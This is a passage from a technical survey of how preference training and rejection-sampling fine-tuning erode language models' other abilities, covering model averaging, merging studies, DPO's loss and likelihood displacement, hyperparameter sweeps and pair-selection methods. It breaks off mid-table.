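The reward model's scores determine only which text the model imitates and don't appear in the loss. Only the ranking within a prompt matters, so the scale of the scores and any constant added to all scores on one prompt have no effect. There is also no β, and the strength of the training depends on n, the number of samples per prompt, and on the number of rounds.

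A short calculation shows how strong the selection is. Suppose that a response scores higher than a fraction u of the model's responses to the same prompt, and that there are no ties. Picking the best of n samples makes that response n · u^(n−1) times as likely as before. With n = 32, the very best responses become 32 times as likely. A response at the 90th percentile becomes about 1.2 times as likely, and one at the 80th percentile only 0.03 times. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses gives their KL divergence from the model's ordinary output:

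KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 2.5 for n = 32. Fine-tuning only approximates the selected distribution, but each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so the shifts can accumulate.

The model writes new samples at the start of each round, so its training text is never more than one round old, and the method is only partly off-policy. When Lin and colleagues combined this method with techniques to prevent forgetting, they ran the ten rounds once, saved the selected samples, and then fine-tuned the reference model on them with each technique added. These later runs, however, were offline, and most of their training text came from versions of the model that had already received some alignment training.

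### Rising reward and falling benchmarks

Lin and colleagues tested common sense, reading comprehension and translation. The common sense tests were ARC (school science questions), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and RACE, although RACE is really a set of reading questions from school exams. The reading comprehension tests were SQuAD and DROP, scored by how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The translation test was from French to English, scored by overlap with a reference translation. They did not test mathematics or programming.

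As training continued, the reward rose while reading and translation scores kept falling. Common sense scores rose at first and then fell. Someone who tested common sense only before and after training could have found a gain, no change or a loss, depending on when training stopped.

Lin and colleagues also trained OpenLLaMA-3B with PPO and DPO, and it lost abilities with both, as it had with rejection sampling. At a given reward, the model lost less with rejection sampling than with DPO, but they do not consider this comparison fair because DPO never optimises the reward model's score directly.

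### Comparing ways to limit the loss

The table lists the main techniques. Here θ stands for all the parameters of the model after alignment training and θ₀ for those of the reference model.

| Technique | How it works | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keep the model from an earlier round | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| Weight penalty | Subtract a charge for the distance between θ and θ₀ | Two measures of distance, five strengths each |
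| LoRA | Freeze the original weights and train small added matrices | Ranks (sizes of the matrices) from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalise differences between the old and new models' outputs | Three strengths |
| Replay | Mix in pretraining text | From a quarter to four times as much as the alignment data |
| Model averaging | Mix the old and new parameters after training | Mixing ratios from 0 to 1 |

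All the techniques reduced forgetting, but they also lowered the reward. A single result per technique therefore proves little, because training less can also avoid forgetting. Lin and colleagues instead varied the strength of each technique and plotted reward against benchmark score. A higher curve means the technique preserves more ability at the same reward. Model averaging, the simplest technique, had a higher curve than nearly all the others.

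Replay, the main exception, did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even when it used four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Lin and colleagues suspect that the sample of pretraining text, far below 1% of the full 1.2 trillion tokens, was too small to represent every ability. Most developers who start from someone else's model cannot replay the original pretraining text, because it is rarely public.

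Lin and colleagues tested the KL penalty separately, in PPO runs with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but model averaging again gave the better trade-off. This agrees with OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT.

The alignment scores in these curves are weaker evidence than the benchmark scores, because Lin and colleagues measured alignment mainly with their own reward model. If part of the gain in reward was over-optimisation, then some of the reward lost through averaging was of no benefit to users.

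### How model averaging works

Averaging replaces each parameter with a mixture of its values before and after alignment training:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ = θ₀ + α · (θ − θ₀)

The merged model is the reference model at α = 0 and the fully trained model at α = 1. If a weight went from 0.50 to 0.60 during training, α = 0.2 gives 0.52. The merged model is no larger than either original and takes no more compute to run. Trying a different α doesn't require repeating the training.

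Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which reduced forgetting in their experiments without hurting alignment. The paper consistently defines α as the new model's share of the average, so this setting keeps only a fifth of the change from alignment training. It would be surprising if so little were enough, and the recommendation would be easier to believe if α were the old model's share.

Their explanation for the success of averaging concerns the features, or patterns in the input, on which the models rely. Suppose that two models each use n features, that n_o of these are the same in both, and that each feature fails with probability p. The averaged model can draw on 2n − n_o different features. If the two tasks are similar, features from either model help with both, and a larger and more varied set is less likely to fail all at once. If the tasks have nothing in common, one model's features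 are useless for the other's task. For a simple one-layer classifier, Lin and colleagues prove that averaging improves accuracy more for similar tasks than for unrelated ones, by

F(√2 · (1 − p) · n / √(n + n_o)) − F((1 − p) · √n)

where F is a cumulative distribution function, which never falls as its argument grows. If both models use exactly the same features (n_o = n), the two terms are equal and similarity brings no extra benefit. If they share none, the first argument is √2 times the second.

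Lin and colleagues argue that, in a language model, chat and reading comprehension have more in common in the early layers, which represent words and simple patterns, than in the later ones. Averaging only the early layers should therefore help most. They divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the first block improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, and it did the same for models trained with PPO and DPO.

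This fits the explanation but does not establish it. The changes to the early layers may have been harmful by-products of training, in which case undoing them would also improve both scores.

The layer experiment led to heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each of the three blocks its own ratio and keeps the average ratio fixed. Lin and colleagues generated responses with the aligned model, selected about 2,000 of the highest-scoring ones, and searched for the three ratios that made the merged model most likely to produce them. The search uses no benchmark data. Heterogeneous averaging improved on plain averaging for all three training methods. Dividing the model into six or nine blocks raised the reward further but lowered reading scores, so the gain over plain averaging was slightly smaller.

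They also tried using labelled reading-comprehension data to choose a merging ratio for each layer, following an existing method called AdaMerging. The merged model did poorly on common sense, so tuning the merge to protect reading comprehension did not protect the other abilities.

### Larger models trained with DPO

Lin and colleagues then applied the refined method to two public chat models already trained with DPO. Zephyr-7B-β is based on Mistral-7B, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma on Google's Gemma-7B. The table compares each DPO model with its merged version at α = 0.2. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons.

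| Model | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense (%) | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Merged | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Merged | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose slightly, which is encouraging. But AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 9% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and neither improvement in win rate is convincing by itself. The table also leaves out the models from before DPO, so we can see that merging helped slightly, but not how much performance DPO had lost or what share of it merging recovered.

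*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, includes those missing scores. The team ran fully off-policy DPO on UltraFeedback, then merged each trained model with its starting point. The benchmark average covers seven categories, including mathematics, programming, reading and knowledge, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

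| | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average before DPO | 41.8 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| After DPO | 41.8 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| After plain averaging | 42.0 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaEval before DPO | 3.99 | 10.71 | 22.92 |
| After DPO | 4.79 | 11.66 | 24.10 |
| After plain averaging | 3.83 | 10.01 | 24.12 |

DPO did not lower the benchmark average of any of the three models, so averaging had little lost performance to recover. After averaging, both Qwen models scored lower on AlpacaEval than they had either before or after DPO. Two other, more complex merging methods also lowered the Qwen models' AlpacaEval scores.

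Lu, Yu and colleagues concluded that a single merge at the end comes too late, and they built merging into the training. At every step, their optimiser randomly drops most of the proposed parameter changes and adds a very small push in the direction in which SFT had moved the model:

θ_new = θ + (1 − a) · S(Δθ) + a · S(θ_ref − θ_base)

Here Δθ is the ordinary update and θ_base is the pretrained model before SFT. S keeps a random subset of the entries and sets the rest to zero, and a is very small, about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the best setting for the smallest model. Compared with ordinary DPO training, this raised the benchmark averages by 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points and the AlpacaEval scores by 0.05, 0.28 and 1.57.

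The advantage was larger when β, which sets how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point, was small. With β = 0.1, a closely related version of the optimiser did about as well as ordinary training on Qwen1.5-7B. With β = 0.001, ordinary training lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from about 6.9 to 6.25, while the new optimiser kept it above 6.9. The optimiser's main drawback is that it needs extra memory to store a second set of parameter differences.

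### Evidence against merging

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. They merged each of three public seven-billion-parameter models with an earlier checkpoint. Qwen2.5-Coder had gone through a long second pretraining on code, while OpenThinker and OpenThinker3 had been trained on large sets of worked reasoning examples.

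Mixing in even a small share of the earlier checkpoint made Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3 perform worse, severely so for OpenThinker3. OpenThinker improved slightly overall, but the merged model got a moderate number of questions wrong that the trained model had answered correctly.

Harmon and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They merged only two checkpoints, whereas other researchers often merge eight or more, and their models had probably moved further from their starting points than is usual in research on merging. Lin and colleagues also merged two checkpoints, so the number of checkpoints can't explain the contrast between the two studies. The distance between the checkpoints is a more plausible explanation.

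### Evidence for merging in 2026

Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (October 2026). They wanted to teach new skills to models that had already finished post-training. The usual worry is that SFT on other models' text causes forgetting. One alternative is on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers while a copy that has seen the solution supplies a target for every token.

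In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned from 1,533 hard mathematics problems with solutions by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new task was about 100 similar problems it had not seen, and the old tasks were three sets of competition problems. Without merging, neither SFT nor self-distillation improved on the original model at any of nine learning rates. Scaling down the weight changes from SFT, using Lin and colleagues' formula, improved performance on both the new and old tasks. Self-distillation did better than SFT without merging, but not when both methods used merging.

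Wu and colleagues then changed where the model learns the update. In a method they call grafting, they fine-tune an earlier checkpoint, the donor, and add the resulting change to the finished model:

θ_new = θ_post + λ · (θ_donor, tuned − θ_donor)

With the finished model as its own donor, this is plain averaging with λ in place of α.

They use an earlier donor because post-training makes a model process new problems too much like the ones it was recently trained on. In a simplified model with two groups of parameters, one for the old task and one for the new, a share ε of the new-task input goes to the old group. Fine-tuning then changes the old group ε/(1 − ε) times as much as the new one, which is a ninth as much when ε is 0.1 and two thirds as much when ε is 0.4. An earlier checkpoint should have a smaller ε, so its update should disturb the old skill less.

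OLMo-3-7B has many published intermediate checkpoints, so they could be compared directly as donors. The pretrained model was a better donor than the version after SFT, which was better than the version after DPO. Some checkpoints from before the end of pretraining were better than the fully pretrained model. Fine-tuning the final model directly was worst.

One experiment closely resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Qwen3-1.7B made up to 32 attempts at each problem, and the researchers kept one correct solution for each problem it solved. Grafting matched merged SFT on new problems and scored about eight points higher on the old ones. But the researchers selected solutions using verified answers rather than a learned reward model, so reward model errors could not affect the selection.

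### Why the results differ

The size of the update probably explains much of the difference. For a small change Δ in the parameters, Wu and colleagues use a standard approximation for how far the model's behaviour on old inputs moves:

KL ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive those outputs are to each parameter. Keeping only a share λ of the update multiplies this quantity by λ². The improvement on the new task, if it is roughly proportional to the size of the update, shrinks only by λ. Halving the update would then keep half of the benefit and a quarter of the disturbance.

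This argument depends on the update being small. Wu and colleagues trained on one or two thousand mathematics problems and Lin and colleagues on about twenty thousand responses, while the models that Harmon and colleagues tested had been trained far more heavily. When two sets of parameters are far apart, the approximation can fail, and a weighted average of them may be a worse model than either one.

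The studies also measured different things. In their main comparison, Harmon and colleagues count a loss whenever the merged model misses a question that the trained model answered correctly. A merge that restores old knowledge but gives up some of the new skill therefore still has losses counted against it. Their tests cover close to a hundred subject areas, whereas the "old" tasks in Wu and colleagues' mathematics experiments were competition mathematics too, so the new training could plausibly help with them directly.

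In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues taught Qwen3-1.7B a set of 1,125 facts about an invented world, which have little to do with competition mathematics. To get the best result, they had to both scale the update and leave out up to 1% of it, at the parameters to which the old skill was most sensitive. With the better of their two methods for choosing what to leave out, removing 0.1% was enough. The model then answered 99.5% of reworded questions about the new facts correctly, while its mathematics performance stayed at or above the original level. Wu and colleagues found the values of λ and the share to leave out by trying many settings, and they leave predicting good values to future work.

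## Learning from fixed preference pairs: a DPO study across five Qwen3 sizes

A-LoL and rejection-sampling fine-tuning discard the worse responses and train a model to imitate the better ones. DPO uses both, training the model on a fixed set of preference pairs to widen the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected responses. Experiments have given conflicting results on how this affects a model's other abilities, partly because the effect depends strongly on β and on the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update.

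### From the optimal policy to a loss

The KL-penalised objective has the optimum π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

So the optimal policy reveals the reward it was optimised for, apart from the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, subtraction removes the term:

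r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The earlier example with three responses confirms this. Their rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and at β = 1 the logarithms of their probability ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each logarithm is lower than the corresponding reward by log Z(x), which is 0.77, so the differences between the logarithms equal the differences between the rewards.

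The Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference between two rewards. Rafailov and colleagues therefore inserted this expression into it and replaced the unknown optimum π* with the policy π that they wanted to train:

L = −log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Computing the loss for each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under each of the two models. Rafailov and colleagues call β · log(π/π_ref) the implicit reward because it serves as the reward.

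DPO needs no reward model during training, but it does need labeled preference pairs. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored the responses, and these scores were used to label one response in each pair as chosen. Any bias in the scores, such as higher scores for longer answers, reaches the policy through the labels. The labels also record only which response scored higher, so a pair scored 9 and 2 has the same label as a pair scored 6 and 5.

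When the pairs come from people or other models, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the data but doesn't remove it.

### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · w · (∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x))

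where w is σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). A step against the gradient pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The weight w starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy and the reference model are still identical. It then shrinks for pairs that the policy ranks correctly and grows for those it ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model could degenerate.

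β determines how far the policy must move before w becomes small. A lead of one point in implicit reward requires a gap of 10 between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1, but a gap of 100 at β = 0.01. A small β therefore lets the policy drift further.

The loss depends only on the gap, which leaves the chosen response itself unprotected. The table shows three policies at β = 0.1.

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Loss | Probability of the chosen response |
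|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | Unchanged |
| +5 | −5 | 0.313 | About 150 times higher |
| −3 | −13 | 0.313 | About 20 times lower |

The last two policies have the same loss. In the last one, the rejected response has become about 440,000 times less likely, and both responses have lost probability to other text, which may be better or worse than either. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It can happen without a dramatic change in the model's writing. In a response of 100 tokens, a log-ratio of −3 means that each token has become about 3% less likely on average.

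It may seem odd that the chosen response can lose probability when the gradient contains a term that raises it. The reason is that both responses depend on the same parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of their log-probabilities. After one small update on the pair, the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The first part is the intended push upwards, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down. If the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the larger one, the side effect outweighs the intended push and the chosen response becomes less likely. The loss falls in either case, because the gap changes in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative.

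*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) supports this account with a score called CHES, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. The experiment ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, training on higher-scoring groups lowered the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. Other measures of similarity didn't predict the effect. Choosing pairs more carefully is therefore one possible remedy.

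Another way to limit displacement is to change the loss. Pipano and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace the KL divergence with other measures of distance and derive a condition these must meet to keep the probabilities of both responses from approaching zero. Their loss meets this condition, but they describe its practical performance only as competitive with DPO's. Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *C2-DPO*, limit how much probability can move between the two responses and report improvements over DPO on several models. Displacement is not in itself a loss of capability, since the probability may go to good answers.

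### Seventy settings on five models

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO many times on the same data to find out how much the settings matter. They used Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model with SFT on about 1.9 million examples to produce the reference model. DPO then made one pass over 258,622 preference pairs from the Olmo 3 project, in about 2,000 updates.

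Mahadik and colleagues trained each model with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They extended the grid where the results looked promising, for a total of 70 combinations across the five sizes, and used one random seed for each.

The study measured the results on eleven benchmarks. Four of them (Elo, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval) test chat and use a judge model. The other seven are static tests with fixed answers or automatic checks, covering science (ARC and GPQA), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (HellaSwag and PIQA), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

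The DPO settings made a large difference, even when models learned from the same preference pairs. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is a Bradley-Terry score on another scale, where a lead of d points means a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the best model would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. The best model was 176 points above the SFT checkpoint, which puts the worst about 119 points below it. The SFT checkpoint would win about two thirds of comparisons with that worst model.

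### Chat quality and static tests favour different settings

To combine benchmarks with different scales, Mahadik and colleagues standardised each one within a model size and averaged the results. The table shows the settings with the highest average on each group of tests, with learning rates in millionths.

| Model size | Chat: learning rate | Chat: β | Static: learning rate | Static: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
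| 0.6B | 8 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.01 |
| 4B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 8B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.02 |

In the three larger models, the static average peaked at learning rates five to ten times as high as the best ones for chat. Several of these settings lie at the edge of the grid, so the true optima may be even further apart. If DPO steadily eroded knowledge and reasoning, the gentlest training should have given the best static scores.

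This is evidence against a simple trade-off in which more preference training always reduces ability further, but the static average is a rough measure. TruthfulQA and IFEval measure qualities that preference data may well reward, so a gain on them isn't evidence that untargeted abilities survived. The static tests also ranked the settings inconsistently, with an average correlation between their rankings of −0.10 to 0.27, depending on model size, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the chat tests. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between abilities, and some is probably noise. GPQA has only 198 questions, so its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, yet it has the same weight in the average as HellaSwag, which has 10,042.

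The static average also cannot show whether DPO caused a capability loss. After standardisation, a score of zero means average among the DPO runs for that model size, not equal to the SFT checkpoint. If every run had lost ten points in mathematics, the standardised scores would be the same as if every run had gained ten. The 176-point gain over the SFT checkpoint is in chat quality. Checking whether other capabilities declined would require comparing the raw scores on each static test with the checkpoint's.

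Losses can also be uneven within a single ability. *CapTrack* (2026) breaks broad abilities into parts and evaluates models after instruction tuning, DPO or both. In its citation test, models kept citing sources in the correct format but mostly declined at citing the right source. Mahadik and colleagues likewise advise developers who tune for chat to check each static benchmark separately.

The chat results don't seem to depend on which model judges them. Two judges, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, produced nearly the same overall ranking of the nine shared settings for every model with at least 1.7 billion parameters, with correlations of at least 0.90. At 0.6 billion parameters the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the responses were too similar in quality for the judges to distinguish.

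### Validation loss and borrowed settings

The DPO loss on held-out pairs did not reliably identify good settings, so developers could not use it to avoid most of this testing. Mahadik and colleagues measured this with normalised regret, which is 0 for the best setting in a grid and 1 for the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest held-out loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the static tests and 0.62 on chat. At 0.6 billion parameters, this method selected the worst setting for chat.

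One reason is that losses at different values of β aren't comparable. If the two log-ratios differ by 10, the same model has a loss of 0.64 at β = 0.01 and 0.51 at β = 0.04. But comparing only runs with the same β didn't solve the problem. The correlation between validation loss and the overall benchmark average ranged from strong but in the wrong direction (−0.67) at 0.6 billion parameters to fairly useful (0.67) at 14 billion. Likelihood displacement suggests a deeper reason, which is that the loss contains no information about what text gains probability when both recorded responses lose it.

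Validation loss was a better predictor in an earlier, exploratory search by the same team, which used differently trained SFT models and a much wider range of settings. There, lower loss went with better static scores (an average correlation of 0.67), but hardly with better chat scores (0.16). The loss may help rule out very bad settings but be useless for choosing among reasonable ones.

Copying settings from a related model was unreliable too. The best overall setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst of the nine shared settings for the 4-billion one. Changing the data mattered as much. When 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback replaced the Olmo pairs, the best of the nine settings for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models became the worst, and the worst became the best. The new best settings had a learning rate four times as high. However, the UltraFeedback runs had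 only 469 updates, less than a quarter as many as the Olmo runs, so the higher learning rate may have worked better partly because it compensated for shorter training.

Short trial runs on the target model worked better. The ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation with the final ranking of 0.63 to 0.90.

### Ten benchmarks over five epochs

In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) tracked both chat quality and general ability over five epochs (passes through the data). They compared DPO with their own method, MMPO, on about 73,000 pairs, mostly from UltraFeedback. The models had 135 million, 360 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

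MMPO starts from a different idea. It treats the two responses as samples of what the model might write and maximises their combined probability, with a bonus for the chosen one. The code in the paper adds a second term that resembles DPO's:

L = −log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)) − log σ(s_w − s_l)

Each score s is the policy's log-probability for a response plus a bonus that depends on β and the reference model. The bonus doesn't change as the policy learns.

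The two terms partly cancel. The first equals −s_w − log(1 + e^(s_l − s_w)), and the second equals +log(1 + e^(s_l − s_w)), so the loss is −s_w. Its gradient is −∇ log π(y_w|x), the gradient of SFT on the chosen response. Neither the rejected response nor β affects training.

This explains why MMPO is stable when β changes, which Najafi and Fyshe present as its main strength. By the same algebra, removing a normalisation step from the bonus should have changed nothing except through rounding. They report slightly different results after removing it, which hints at how noisy the experiments are. Their study is most useful as a comparison between DPO and imitation of the chosen responses.

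They measured general ability by averaging accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics. They measured chat quality by how often two judge models preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model it started from, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% means no change. For each method, the table gives the checkpoint with the highest benchmark average and the one with the highest win rate.

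| Model | Method | Learning rate | Best benchmark average (win rate there) | Best win rate (benchmark average there) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | MMPO | 0.0005 | 34.4 (61.9) | 68.1 (34.1) |
| 135M | DPO | 0.0005 | 33.1 (6.2) | 16.3 (32.8) |
| 360M | MMPO | 0.0005 | 36.6 (66.5) | 67.5 (36.5) |
| 360M | DPO | 0.00005 | 36.6 (57.1) | 71.8 (35.0) |
| 1B | MMPO | 0.0005 | 46.7 (64.0) | 67.3 (43.9) |
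| 1B | DPO | 0.0005 | 47.7 (46.6) | 51.5 (43.7) |
| 8B | MMPO | 0.0001 | 56.4 (57.1) | 63.4 (54.8) |
| 8B | DPO | 0.00001 | 59.2 (64.0) | 64.5 (57.4) |

Najafi and Fyshe conclude that all the methods had reduced accuracy somewhat by the fifth epoch, and that MMPO preserves general abilities better. The table only partly supports the second claim. On the 8-billion-parameter model, one DPO checkpoint had both a higher benchmark average and a higher win rate than any MMPO checkpoint. But they report that DPO's average on this model fell more than MMPO's after three epochs, so DPO's advantage depended on stopping training early enough.

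DPO did badly on the two models trained at a learning rate of 0.0005 and well on the two trained at much lower rates. Najafi and Fyshe had chosen the rates by how often the model ranked held-out pairs correctly. Mahadik and colleagues found that a similar measure, ranking accuracy on the training pairs, was a good guide for their two smallest models but not for the three larger ones. The poor results at 135 million and 1 billion parameters are therefore probably due more to the tuning than to DPO.

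Choosing a checkpoint by win rate alone could mean accepting lower benchmark scores. For the 8-billion-parameter DPO model, the last half-point gain in win rate coincided with a 1.8-point drop on the benchmarks. For the 1-billion-parameter model, a five-point gain in win rate coincided with a drop of almost four points.

The benchmark average also understates how much a model has deteriorated. Random guessing on these ten tests would score about 29%, so a model at 34% has very little measurable ability to lose. At one checkpoint, the smallest DPO model lost about 94% of comparisons with its starting point, yet its benchmark average was only 1.4 points below MMPO's best. Multiple-choice tests also don't require the model to write out a solution. In Du and colleagues' experiments, for example, DPO slightly raised accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU but lowered scores in written mathematics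 and programming.

### Does DPO cause sudden losses?

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) argues that a small change in β can cause abrupt changes in ability and lasting damage. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B with 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. The runs used LoRA and were short, with 200 updates on batches of four pairs.

Fourteen small probes measured the results: three on logic, three on arithmetic, four on output format, two on resisting false claims and two on negation. Each probe compares the length-adjusted probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, and a positive margin means the right answer has the higher one. The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B. The preference margin is DPO's own measure of how much higher the chosen responses score than the rejected ones.

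| β | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Preference margin | Preference margin / β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 2.81 | 4.44 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 2.34 | −0.62 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 2.66 | −1.11 | 6.7 | 1,120 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | 2.67 | −1.11 | 7.3 | 910 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 2.71 | −1.00 | 5.0 | 560 |
| 0.010 | 0.04 | 2.75 | −0.90 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 2.67 | −1.17 | 5.0 | 250 |
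| 0.100 | −0.38 | 2.47 | −1.24 | 8.3 | 83 |

The logic margin was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, which Pollanen interprets as a narrow region with sharp boundaries. A gradual rise and fall with some noise would fit the results about as well. All six margins between β = 0.008 and 0.020 lie within 0.16 of zero, and the standard deviation across seeds was about 0.13 at β = 0.006, the noisiest setting. The logic margin is also an average of three questions. At β = 0.010 their margins were −0.62, 2.38 and −1.62, so a single question made the average positive.

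Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure, the reverse of the usual interpretation. If the preference margin includes the factor β, as it does in the DPO loss, dividing it by β gives the gap between the log-ratios. This gap was more than 30 times as large at the smallest β as at the largest, so the policy moved furthest where Pollanen considers the pressure weakest. The falling scores at high β might then mean that the model stayed closer to its original behaviour and improved less, not that training damaged it. The untrained model's scores on the same probes would settle this, but the sweep starts at β = 0.0005 and doesn't include them.

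The evidence for lasting damage has a similar gap. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B for 200 updates at β = 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01, and compared it with a model trained for 200 updates at 0.01. Across five seeds, the logic margin averaged −0.12 for the first model and 0.29 for the second. The first model also had twice as much training, so the extra training, rather than the higher β, could have caused the difference. A run of 400 updates at 0.01 would separate the two explanations.

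The sharp change also did not appear in the other two models. Qwen-1.5-7B's scores changed smoothly, and LLaMA-2-7B's logic margin stayed negative, even across learning rates that differed by a factor of 20. Pollanen doesn't claim that the pattern is universal. *Capability Traps in DPO* also finds lasting damage, in mathematics and formatting, but its experiment on three open models is so similar to Pollanen's that it hardly counts as independent evidence.

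The evidence better supports a more modest finding, that the relationship between preference margins and logic margins differed between the two models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the settings with the highest preference margins had the lowest logic margins, with a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 values of β. In Mistral-7B, the correlation was weakly positive (0.27). Mahadik and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency with validation loss, using far broader tests and larger training runs.

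Other experiments don't point to a single dangerous value of β either. In the Qwen3 grid, the best overall results came at β = 0.01 for every model size with the Olmo pairs, but at 0.04 for four of the five sizes with UltraFeedback. The grid's neighbouring β values are a factor of two apart, though, so it could have missed a very narrow dangerous range. In Najafi and Fyshe's DPO runs, β = 0.01 produced the highest win rate on the 360-million-parameter model. On the 1-billion-parameter model, which was trained with a learning rate ten times as high, the win rate at the same β fell from 44.7% to 11.8%.

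## Selecting preference pairs that do less damage: the BALIGN experiments

Kim and colleagues studied which preference pairs make a model lose abilities that the training does not target. They varied the pairs and kept the DPO settings fixed, while the Qwen3 experiments mostly did the reverse. Their method, BALIGN, gives every pair a risk score before training and keeps only the lowest-scoring pairs. It needs at most one pass of the reference model over the data, while several rival methods compute a gradient for every pair or train extra models.

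### Three features of a preference pair

The reference margin measures how strongly the reference model already favours the chosen response. With n_w and n_l for the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, it is

Δp = log π_ref(y_w|x) / n_w − log π_ref(y_l|x) / n_l

Kim and colleagues argue that a margin far from zero is risky in either direction. If it is large and positive, the model already has the preference, so training disturbs the parameters while teaching the model little. If it is large and negative, training has to reverse a strong opposite preference, which requires a large change to the parameters.

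Large gradients from improbable text are a more likely cause of this than DPO's pair weights, which all start at 0.5 and so can't explain it initially. In SFT experiments, *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traced much of the forgetting to tokens where the model confidently expected something else. Leaving out tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and uncertainty nearly eliminated it. In a pair with a large positive margin, the rejected response is the less probable text, and lowering its probability further could be similarly disruptive.

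The next feature is the length difference, n_w − n_l. Let a and b be the average log-ratios per token, log(π/π_ref), for the chosen and rejected responses. The DPO margin m, which is the gap between the two total log-ratios, is then a · n_w − b · n_l. Rearranging gives

m = (a + b)/2 · (n_w − n_l) + (a − b) · (n_w + n_l)/2

The first term comes from the difference in length between the two responses. The second, which Kim and colleagues call quality-driven, comes from raising the probability of the chosen response's tokens more than that of the rejected response's tokens.

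| Chosen response | Rejected response | Length term | Quality term | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
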